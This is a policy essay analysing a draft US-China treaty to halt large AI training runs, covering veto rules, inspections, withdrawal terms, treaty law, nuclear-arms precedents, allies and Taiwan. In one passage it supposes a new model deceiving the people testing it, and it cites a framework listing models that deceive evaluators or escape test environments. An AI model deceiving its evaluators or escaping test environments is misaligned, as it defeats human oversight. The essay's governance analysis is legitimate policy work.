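Article X of the draft partly compensates by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort and requiring the Technical Body to give both of them everything it learns. So even if China's vote prevented an official finding, Washington could still reach its own conclusion.

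Article XII then allows any member with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions" against a project that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. Except in an emergency, a government should first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An appeal would be no use against either key-holder, because China and the United States also have vetoes on the Council.

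Members can act without the Council's permission. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the government that carried out the attack could block a finding that it was unnecessary. The consensus rule therefore protects both a key-holder that breaks out of the arrangement and one that attacks on weak evidence.

Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that governments will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules may deter violations and limit abuse. The article does require an attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. But the precedents they cite are attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and neither country had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and China's promise under Article XII not to treat the strike as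 provocative would be a poor safeguard. Since both governments know this, each might doubt that the other would attack, and the threat would deter less than it appears to.

#### Inspections that the accused cannot block

Negotiators could close part of the gap by changing who has to agree. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is nearly the opposite of theirs. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. This rule wouldn't work in a council made up only of the United States and China, because neither could vote.

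The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow offer a better model for two parties. New START, which took effect in 2011, let each side conduct up to 18 inspections a year without needing the other's agreement to each one. The MIRI draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. Negotiators could turn that cap into a right, so that the United States and China could each demand up to 20 inspections of the other a year, with access within 24 hours and no vote.

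Inspections still depend on the host letting inspectors in. In August 2022, after a pause during the pandemic, Russia refused to let American inspectors return under New START. Negotiators could allow either government to respond to a refused inspection, again without a vote, by withholding licences for the other's large training clusters until inspectors had visited the site. Ordinary AI services would continue. A falsely accused government would then have to host inspectors for a day. A government with something to hide would have to show the site or lose the use of its largest declared clusters, though any undeclared chips without locks would keep running.

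## What happens if one government changes its view of the danger?

A government that joined a halt because it feared frontier training may keep every rule for six years, then lose that fear and want the halt to end. Or, after both governments have let larger runs resume, one may become alarmed and want the old limit back. Finke expects governments to revise their assessments of AI faster than in most other policy fields, and therefore to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out.

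### Evidence, politics and advantage

A government might change its position because it has new evidence, such as a reliable method of finding hidden goals in a model. It might have a new leader who never shared the old one's fears. Or its interests might have changed, perhaps because its factories can now make enough chips for a large training run.

The other government's response should depend on why the first changed its view. If the reason is new evidence, the other government should examine it carefully and might change its own view as well. If the reason is a new leader, the other government could wait a few years for the next one. If the first government is seeking an advantage, the other has reason to refuse or to ask for something in return.

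A change of leader can be enough to change a government's view of the danger. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020 under Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden and gave notice again in 2025 after Trump's return, though the climate science had not reversed. A twenty-year halt would span five American presidential terms. Chinese leaders change less often, but a sitting leader can also come to see the danger differently.

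From outside, these causes are hard to tell apart. A government that wants a commercial advantage will claim to have new evidence, and a government with real evidence may have to keep part of it secret. The causes also tend to occur together, since a new president may appoint advisers who read the same test results differently and also care more about beating China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that when an American safety proposal also aims to preserve the American lead, Beijing is likely to assess both its safety benefits and its effect on competition. He was discussing Amodei's call to slow down, but Beijing would probably assess a request to speed up the same way.

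Suppose China thinks that each year there is a 5% chance the United States will find sound evidence of safety and ask to resume, and a 15% chance it will ask for some other reason. If a request arrives, China would put the chance that it rests on sound evidence at only 25% (5 ÷ 20). China would therefore be sceptical even if the American government were honest.

The United States could make a request to resume training more believable by accepting a disadvantage. For example, American laboratories might offer to start seven months after the Chinese ones, giving up their lead. If 90% of honest governments would make that offer but only 20% of self-interested ones would, China should raise its estimate of the probability that the United States is honest from 25% to 60%. Similarly, a government that becomes more worried about the danger can make its request for a halt more believable by stopping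 its own laboratories first.

### If one government decides that training is safe

Suppose that in the sixth year of a halt, the United States concludes that runs of 10^25 FLOP are safe and China disagrees. The United States could try to persuade China, offer it something, wait, withdraw or cheat.

The best outcome would be for the Americans to persuade the Chinese, but they would have to argue from smaller models because the halt forbids the larger ones that would settle the question. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the Technical Body can test those smaller models and give governments a summary of the results. A government gets no access to a model it didn't train unless the owner agrees. A Chinese team that doubted an American result would therefore need an American company's permission to repeat the test on the same model. A company that wanted to resume training would have good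 reason to agree.

The existing diplomacy might help a little. If the AI dialogue led to shared testing methods, those could help a government show that training is safe. The incident channel is for reporting problems, so it would be more useful to a government that had become alarmed.

If persuasion fails, the United States could offer tariff cuts, but if China consented in exchange for them, it would no longer be checking the evidence. The United States could also wait for researchers to add to the evidence and present the results at one of the review conferences, which the draft schedules every three years. But a president with two years left in office might not want to leave the decision to a successor. Cheating would risk detection and retaliation, as any breakout would. The draft permits the United States to act alone only by withdrawing.

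#### Twelve months' notice or four

Any right to withdraw weakens a dual-key rule. If a government can give notice, leave, and then resume training, the other government's veto only delays that training by the length of the notice period.

Article XV of the MIRI draft allows a member to leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording is standard in nuclear treaties, and it lets the departing government decide for itself whether the condition is met. Evidence that AI is safer than feared would hardly jeopardise a country's supreme interests, but the United States could argue that an unnecessary ban would.

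A member that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems after it leaves, including any above the agreement's thresholds. It must either place its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100s under "Executive Council-approved control" or make them permanently inoperable. Even then, other members could take Protective Actions, such as sabotage or air strikes, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

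An American government that left the agreement because it thought training was safe would therefore lose both the chips it wanted to train on and most of the country's existing AI services. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, but argue that they are justified because one country's exit could set off a race.

Finke recommends four months' notice and does not propose any surrender of chips. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, once far behind, has acquired enough chips for a run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free to train before that country catches up. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four months.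 That is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

With 12 months' notice, a member in this position might still be waiting eight months after the outsider's data centre opened. Scher and colleagues instead propose cutting off the outsider's chip supply and, as a last resort, attacking its facilities.

A four-month notice period makes less sense when the disagreement is between the two key-holders. If the United States withdrew, China would get four months' warning, after which an American cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in another 29 days. China would probably spend those five months preparing its own run, and the halt would be over. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

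The MIRI terms have the opposite problem. They require a government to give up its AI industry to leave lawfully, so it may prefer to break the agreement and keep its chips. Finke warns that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little national sovereignty, especially if nobody can switch off the violator's data centres.

A government can also use notice of withdrawal as a threat. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It left in 2003, though many members still don't accept that withdrawal as valid. An American president could give notice, see what China offered over the following months, and then decide whether to leave.

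#### A veto over its own exit

The MIRI draft's surrender terms might not work against the United States or China. A withdrawing member remains a party for 12 months after giving notice, and no clause removes it from the Executive Council. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States could veto every proposed custodian for its chips.

Destruction would then be the only option left under the text. But Article V requires owners to destroy chips by methods the Technical Body has approved, and either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The United States could reject those methods too. After 12 months, it would be outside the agreement with its chips still in its own data centres.

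China would have the same power over an American exit. It could reject Canada or Britain as a custodian and leave the United States to choose between destroying its chips and breaking the agreement.

Taking away the departing member's vote would let its rival set the terms alone, and neither government would be likely to join on that basis. It would be better to name the custodians and the methods of destruction before anyone signed, when neither side knew which of them would want to leave.

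If the United States left, China would be the Council's only member. It could then meet the consensus requirement alone, amend any article and raise the limit for its own laboratories. The draft has no clause for replacing a founding member, so negotiators would need to add one or provide that the agreement ends when either founder leaves.

#### Changed circumstances in treaty law

A government might also try to get out of the agreement under general treaty law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain.

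A discovery that training was safe would meet the second condition, because fear of the danger was the reason for the halt. It would probably fail the others. The parties to a halt expect researchers to work on the danger, so it would be hard to call their success unforeseen. The obligation not to train above the limit would also be unchanged, although keeping it would now seem pointless.

The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Hungary argued that political change and new environmental knowledge had released it from a 1977 treaty. The court rejected the argument, partly because the new knowledge had not been completely unforeseen and the treaty already contained ways to take account of it. If a halt on AI training included a procedure for raising its limits, a government that claimed new knowledge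 had released it from the halt could be given the same answer.

Finke thinks Article 62 would most likely apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members had. That use is more plausible, but a member would find it harder to claim that the change was unforeseen if the treaty already provided for outsiders, as the MIRI draft does.

The article can only release a government from an obligation, so it would not help a government that had become more worried about the danger and wanted to impose a stricter one.

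### What happened to two nuclear treaties

#### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

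Finke recounts Bush's argument that the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. There was some new evidence, since North Korea had fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998. The United States also had a new president who had campaigned for missile defence, and a military that no longer had an equal. A Russian official could have believed that any of these was the real reason.

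Russia could not prevent the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate arms treaty that had never entered into force.

The withdrawal was lawful and gave Russia time to respond, because an effective missile shield would take many years to build. A government that withdrew from an AI halt on similar terms would give its rival far less time to respond.

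#### Russia's suspension of New START

New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it announced instead that it was suspending its participation, and accused the United States of failing to comply. The treaty contained no right to suspend. Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped providing the information the United States needed to verify this.

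A government may stop cooperating even if it still believes in the danger that an agreement addresses. Nuclear weapons were still as dangerous when Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, but its relations with the United States had changed, and it had become less willing to accept inspections by an adversary that was arming Ukraine.

In an AI halt, the equivalent would be a government expelling the inspectors while promising not to train anything above the limit. That promise would be less reassuring than Russia's, because the other government can count missile silos from satellite images but can't tell from them what the chips in a data centre are computing.

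#### Why New START was not replaced

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States and Russia disagree about why nothing replaced it. Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Садитесь, тройка!* ("Sit down, three!") that the United States wasn't interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the United States for wanting to use its capacity to expand its nuclear forces, in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since either fear of China's arsenal or a simple desire for more warheads would lead a government to let the caps lapse.

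*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. In October the Kremlin's spokesman was still calling for urgent negotiations and called the situation "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* ("Russia warns of a dangerous gap"). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin, meeting in Shenzhen in November, reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Three governments can agree on that danger without accepting any limit on their weapons.

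Under a dual-key rule, the New START caps would have stayed in force after February 2026 because they would have been the default. But the United States would still have worried about China and could have given notice of withdrawal. A default that favours the halt protects it from neglect and failed negotiations, but much less from a government that actively wants to leave.

### If one government takes alarm after training resumes

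Suppose instead that both governments have raised the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. A year later, a new American model deceives the people testing it, and China wants to restore the old limit. Chinese officials could cite their country's published AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which lists models that deceive evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves among the risks, as Zhao told The Indian Express. American officials see the same test results but think the company can fix the problem.

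#### The thirty-day power

China's quickest way to get a lower limit is to persuade the Director-General that inaction would pose a security risk, because the Director-General can then change the FLOP thresholds immediately. If either government objects to the Director-General's decision, it can't dismiss them on its own, because dismissal requires the consensus of the Council.

The lower limit lasts for thirty days. Keeping it longer requires the Council's approval, which the United States can refuse. If the United States refused, the limit would return to 10^25 FLOP on the thirty-first day.

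Several parts of this power are unclear. The United States might claim that its general veto over the Technical Body lets it cancel the change on the first day, which would make the power almost useless. But no clause stops the Director-General from issuing a new thirty-day order when the last one expires. Twelve such orders would keep the lower limit in place for nearly a year, and the United States would reasonably object that they evaded the Council.

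The Director-General could also use this power to loosen the limit. If a country outside the agreement were close to building a dangerous model, a Director-General might decide that leaving the members' own limit unchanged counted as inaction, and raise it. Thirty days at a higher limit would be enough for a run on 100,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP. The inspectors would still have to approve the run, but negotiators could remove the risk by allowing emergency changes only if they tighten the limit.

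#### New runs and runs under way

China can stop new runs without the Director-General. Its inspectors must approve every run above the Monitored Threshold, so China could tell them to refuse any run above 10^24 FLOP. This would restore the old limit in practice for as long as China wanted.

Such refusals could be unfair because inspectors decide case by case, whereas a lower threshold would apply to everyone. China could block American runs and approve its own, at least until American inspectors began blocking Chinese runs in return.

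A run that has already begun is harder to stop, because inspectors have to approve it only before training starts and Article IV gives them no right to withdraw their approval. The Technical Body can order a pause, even for a whole class of runs, which could have the effect of a lower limit that doesn't expire after thirty days. But a pause is a decision of the Technical Body, so the United States could veto a pause of a US company's run.

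China might then be tempted to take Protective Actions, but its legal case would be weak. Under the draft, a run is presumed to aim at superintelligence only if it is both unauthorised and over the limits, and this run is within a limit that China accepted.

How much this matters depends on how long runs last. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would finish in days, so few would be under way when a government became alarmed, but a run on a much smaller cluster might have months left. Negotiators could remove most of this delay by having inspectors approve a run in ten parts of 10^24 FLOP. On a cluster of 10,000 H100s, an alarmed government would then wait at most about three days until the next approval was due.

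### Should either government be able to restore the limit alone?

Both governments must agree to raise the limit, but lowering it again could require both to agree or let either act alone. The MIRI draft combines these approaches. A reduction in the formal threshold lasts beyond thirty days only if both governments agree, but either government's inspectors can stop new runs.

The table uses the earlier illustrative error rates, in which each government independently recognises unsafe training 80% of the time and wrongly judges safe training to be unsafe 30% of the time. In the last row, each government also has an assumed 10% chance each year, independently, of wanting to restore the limit.

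| | Both to open, both to close | Both to open, either to close |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the limit to 10^25 FLOP | Both must agree | Both must agree |
| Returning to 10^24 FLOP | Both must agree | Either can decide |
| If they disagree after an increase | Larger runs continue | The old limit returns |
| Unsafe training stops | 64% | 96% |
| Safe training stops by mistake | 9% | 51% |
| Larger runs stay legal for four years | 96% | 43% |

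If a mistake could be catastrophic, it is clearly safer to let either government halt training alone. This might also make the first increase in training easier to agree on. A cautious government could accept the increase as a trial if it could reverse its decision alone, but it would have to be nearly certain from the start if reversal needed the other's permission.

Letting either government halt training alone makes investment riskier. Suppose an American company can build a $10 billion data centre that is useful only for runs above the old limit and earns $4 billion a year for four years while those runs remain legal. If both governments must agree to halt the runs, the company can expect to earn about $15.6 billion. If either can halt them alone, it can expect only about $9.7 billion, which is less than the data centre costs. In reality the company could use the chips to run existing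 models, so its loss would be smaller. Still, many companies would hesitate to build, and little training might take place even after both governments agreed to resume it.

A government could also threaten to restore the limit to win concessions. China can ask for a concession once in return for its consent to the first increase. If it can restore the limit whenever it likes, it can ask again before every trade negotiation, and American companies will have more to lose each year. Restoring the limit would also stop China's own large training runs, which should discourage frivolous use of this power, but a country with fewer such runs would lose less.

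The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a rule of this kind, known as snapback. If any participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions that the UN Security Council had lifted would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. One-key closing can therefore formally restore a rule over the objections of great powers without being able to make them obey it.

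Negotiators could reduce the cost by making a one-sided closure temporary. Either government might be allowed to restore the old limit for six months if it published the evidence that worried it. The higher limit would then return unless both agreed to extend the closure. In the example above, a closure would cost the company $2 billion in earnings instead of everything it had yet to earn. Six months would also give both countries enough time to repeat a disputed test, while thirty days might not. The alarmed government would have to accept that the larger runs would resume if it failed to convince the other.

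### What would happen to models already trained?

Restoring the old limit would stop new training, but companies could keep using every model they had trained in the meantime. If American companies had trained ten large models and Chinese companies two, the limit would preserve that difference. A company that expected the limit to return would also have a reason to finish its training run first, which might take only days with 100,000 chips. The limit would therefore have to take effect before the two governments began negotiating about it.

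The MIRI draft would limit each further post-training run on these models to 10^23 FLOP. It doesn't specify whether a company could do many smaller runs in succession on the same model, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

The agreement leaves a larger gap in controlling how trained models are used. Scher and colleagues built it around training because detecting the creation of a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to do research that would substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that once someone had trained a model whose use could cause catastrophic harm, governments would need more invasive controls on use as well as training. A government alarmed by a model trained under the higher limit would face this situation.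 The Technical Body could order the chips turned off, but the government whose company owned the model could veto the order.

A veto would not matter if the company had already published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Zhao told The Indian Express that a developer has little ability to control or withdraw copies once people have downloaded them. Even if the weights stay private, other companies can reproduce some of the model's abilities by training smaller models on its answers, which is called distillation. Some of those smaller training runs might be legal under the old limit, so the world would not return to where it was before the increase.

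When they first raise the limit, the two governments could prepare for the possibility that one of them later changes its mind. They could require companies to keep the weights of any model above the old limit inside monitored data centres for a trial period of, say, two years. During that time, companies could sell access to the model but not publish the weights. They would also have to agree in advance to suspend access if either government restored the old limit. Customers would be slower to depend on a service that might disappear, which would lower its value, but the alarmed government could still have the model switched off.

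## What would become of allies and other states?

Only two governments would hold keys, but the halt would affect every country that makes, owns or wants AI chips. A third state could join the agreement without a key or stay outside it. Taiwan could not easily join, because few governments recognise it as a state, and it could not easily stay outside, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips.

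### Joining without a key

Suppose France has joined the agreement, and the French company Mistral wants to train a language model with 10^23 FLOP. That is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens, and 1,000 H100s could complete the run in three days. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. French officials could forbid the run under French law, but they could not authorise it.

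France would also reveal more than it learned. The Technical Body shares everything it learns with the United States and China, but no clause gives other members the same access. Mistral's secrets would have some protection, because inspectors may not take data out of the building.

If the Chinese inspector refused, France could complain to the Executive Council, where China could block any remedy. France could also recommend an amendment limiting the grounds for refusal, but the Council would not have to adopt it. The Council may invite selected members to "deliberative sessions", where they can join the debate and see sensitive information. France could attend only if both key-holders agreed to invite it, and it could not vote.

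Membership has some advantages. The key-holders pay the whole regular budget, and members can buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. According to MIRI, every signatory has representatives in the division that decides which AI research to restrict, although either key-holder can veto the division's decisions.

Leaving would be harder for France than for a key-holder, because France could not use a veto to avoid surrendering or destroying its chips. A French government would therefore have to treat joining as close to permanent.

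### Staying outside

Under Article VI, members refuse by default to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to any state outside the agreement. They also need the Technical Body's authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. If the Technical Body withheld that authorisation, the harm to an outsider would extend well beyond its AI industry. Scher and colleagues would at first let outsiders rent monitored chips in member countries, but they note that members could end that access too.

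| | Key-holder | Member without a key | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips from members | Presumed allowed | Presumed allowed | Presumed refused |
| Buying chip-making machines from members | Both key-holders must agree | Both key-holders must agree | Presumed refused |
| Changing the rules | Has a veto | May make recommendations | Has no role |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden | Members presume an attempt at superintelligence |

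The last row could have violent consequences. If Brazil stayed outside and a Brazilian laboratory trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit, that presumption would allow members to take Protective Actions under Article XII, which include air strikes as a last resort. Only members can use the draft's complaints procedure, so Brazil would have no right to be heard before an attack.

#### What the law allows

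Brazil would not be breaking the agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. The members could still refuse to sell Brazil chips, because states are largely free to control exports, and trade agreements usually contain security exceptions.

The United States and China can't give themselves a right to launch air strikes on a third country, such as Brazil, by signing an agreement with each other. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. A standing threat to bomb countries outside the agreement might itself be unlawful.

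The Charter has two relevant exceptions, self-defence and action authorised by the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on self-defence. Article XII cites the right in Article 51 of the Charter and adds that "self-defense may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI".

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some international lawyers, including Ian Brownlie, have taken this to rule out force before an attack has begun. Others accept force against an imminent attack, following a standard from the *Caroline* affair. After British forces destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

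Few lawyers accept the use of force against threats that are not imminent. In 2004, a panel advising the UN secretary-general accepted force against imminent attacks but thought governments should take more distant threats to the Security Council. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, advised before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that international law recognised no general right to pre-empt future dangers.

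It would be hard to argue that a training run meets even the *Caroline* standard. The Brazilian laboratory is not attacking anyone and may only want to build a better chatbot. Its model might turn out to be harmless, or the danger might appear months after training.

The best legal argument for the draft is that waiting for a superintelligence to attack would mean waiting until nobody could stop it. John Yoo, a former US Justice Department lawyer, argued in 2003 that the law should weigh the probability and size of the harm, and the risk of missing the last chance to act, as well as how soon the harm would come. On that view, a strike on a project close to superintelligence might be lawful. But Yoo was writing about attacks by hostile states and terrorists, and most lawyers don't share his view. It would also let each government act on its own forecast of what a model might become, the question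 AI experts disagree about most.

Article XII also cites "longstanding precedent", but the record is mixed. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. In 2025, the United States justified its strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as collective self-defence. The Council did not condemn them, but many international lawyers rejected the justification. A strike on the Brazilian laboratory would probably be illegal under current law, though governments' views might shift if most of them came to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

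#### Going through the Security Council

The UN Security Council could make the halt binding on states outside the agreement. Its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member, and in 2004 it used this power to order all states to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. A similar resolution could extend the limit of 10^24 FLOP to countries such as Brazil.

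The United States and China could lift the halt for the agreement's members by themselves. To impose it lawfully on other states, they would need nine of the UN Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. France could ask for a key, or at least the right to approve training runs on French soil, in return for its consent.

The Council would also have to act before any violation occurred. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated Iran for more than three years before its board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The Council then adopted six resolutions. A large training run can finish in a month, so a resolution setting the limit and the penalties in advance would be far more useful than a debate about a run already under way.

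### Could the two powers hold the halt alone?

Based on rankings from 2025, Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China halted without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier in "a couple of years". Developers in other countries still have little of the market. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) describes American companies dominating the premium end and Chinese companies filling every price range below it.

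The French company Mistral is one of the strongest AI developers outside the United States and China. It trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in ten days and 10^25 in a little over three months, but it would need almost three years to reach 10^26. France can therefore already exceed the proposed limit, but it would need many more chips to lead frontier AI development.

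Other countries may have the chips before they have the expertise. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 of its newer chips to South Korea's government and companies. The same year, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, one gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days. American companies would operate much of the campus, but a host government that stayed outside the halt could try to seize it.

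A halt would also make catching up easier in some ways. The frontier would stop moving, and researchers whose work had become illegal in California or Beijing could take jobs in Abu Dhabi unless their own governments stopped them. But outsiders would no longer have new American and Chinese models to copy, and members would stop selling them chips. The two-year guess could therefore be too long or too short. If the halt had to last for decades, as Scher and colleagues expect it might, the two powers would almost certainly need other countries' cooperation, especially from those that make the chips.

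#### The states that make the chips

The supply chain has few alternative suppliers at its critical points. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. Two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the two largest, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

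Allies and other states would not hold a key, but the halt would depend on their cooperation. If South Korea refused to let inspectors into its memory plants, the Technical Body could lose track of new AI chips. If the Netherlands stayed outside the agreement and sold lithography machines to any buyer, other countries could eventually build their own chip factories. Either refusal would undermine the halt over a period of years.

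These states would have less power to stop the United States and China from resuming training. They could refuse to supply new chips, but both countries already have enough for the first large runs. The refusal would affect them a few years later, as their old chips wore out.

Chip-making states that joined would also lose some control over their exports. Either key-holder could stop ASML from selling a lithography machine to Samsung, for example. Washington has already persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. A dual-key halt would make Beijing a second foreign regulator of the company, with power over its sales to China's competitors.

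A small country that uses its position in the supply chain also risks retaliation. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers warned of stoppages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands would be weaker still against the United States and China acting together, since ASML's machines also depend on American components.

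America's partners have been organising the supply chain to keep rivals out. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including South Korea, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). They promised to cooperate in shielding sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration doesn't name China, though Beijing objected to "exclusive groupings". Joining a dual-key halt would be a sharp reversal for South Korea, which would have to open its memory plants to an agency whose decisions China could veto.

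### Taiwan

Scher and colleagues want Taiwan to accept the halt through a special arrangement like the one for its nuclear industry. The United States first inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement signed in 1955, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The IAEA later took over under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and it still carries out inspections there. The agency circulated the text, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), a few months after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations.

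The government in Taipei signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's UN seat. Scher and colleagues mistakenly describe Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. The useful precedent is that Taiwan kept accepting inspections after most of the world had stopped treating it as a state.

Despite the inspections, Taiwan kept seeking the ability to build a nuclear bomb until the late 1980s and volunteered little information about its plutonium facilities, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes secret American confrontations with Taipei in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwan agreed to shut down a research reactor in 1977, but the next year an inspection team found signs of secret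 uranium enrichment. Under renewed pressure, President Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Taiwan's dependence let the United States treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007).

Inspectors found some of the evidence, but American pressure ended the programme, so Taiwan could give in without accepting any authority from Beijing. Under the MIRI draft, however, Beijing would have a veto over the agency that inspected TSMC. Taiwan's government could hardly accept training rules that, as written, would require a Chinese official to come to Taipei and sign for a Taiwanese university's medium-sized run.

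China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites a UN legal opinion that Taiwan is a province of China with "no separate status", so Beijing would see a challenge to its sovereignty if the agreement treated Taiwan as outside any member state. That treatment would also require members to refuse, by default, to send TSMC new machines. If the agreement treated Taiwan as part of China, the United States would concede the point that Taipei cares about most.

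Negotiators have worked around Taiwan's disputed status before. China and Taiwan both belong to APEC, where Taiwan is "Chinese Taipei", and to the World Trade Organization, where Taiwan is a "separate customs territory". An annex to the halt agreement could list TSMC's factories by address, without specifying whose territory they are on, and require that staff from third countries inspect them. American officials could approve training runs in Taiwan after China had reviewed the same data remotely.

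Protective Actions would be more dangerous for Taiwan than for anyone else. China could attack a Taiwanese factory, claiming credible evidence that it was diverting chips to a secret project. Article XII forbids annexation and the use of Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, but China considers Taiwan its own territory. China could also block the Executive Council from finding the attack unjustified. An agreement that both Washington and Taipei could accept would probably have to rule out Protective Actions against Taiwan unless both key-holders approved them.

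### Would Washington trade away its allies' interests?

American allies have reason to fear a bargain made without them. If Washington wanted Beijing's consent to resume training, it could offer to drop its objection to Dutch lithography sales to China, even if the Dutch disagreed. The allies also depend on American AI and have seen how quickly they can lose it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models for everyone who wasn't an American national. The order made no exception for allies and lasted about 18 days, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War* (2026).

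The United States faced similar fears when it negotiated with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s. Soviet missiles threatened Western Europe, but only the two superpowers took part in the talks. In December 1979, NATO had agreed to station 572 new American missiles in five European countries while offering to negotiate. It also set up a Special Consultative Group, in which American officials briefed the allies and heard their views during the talks.

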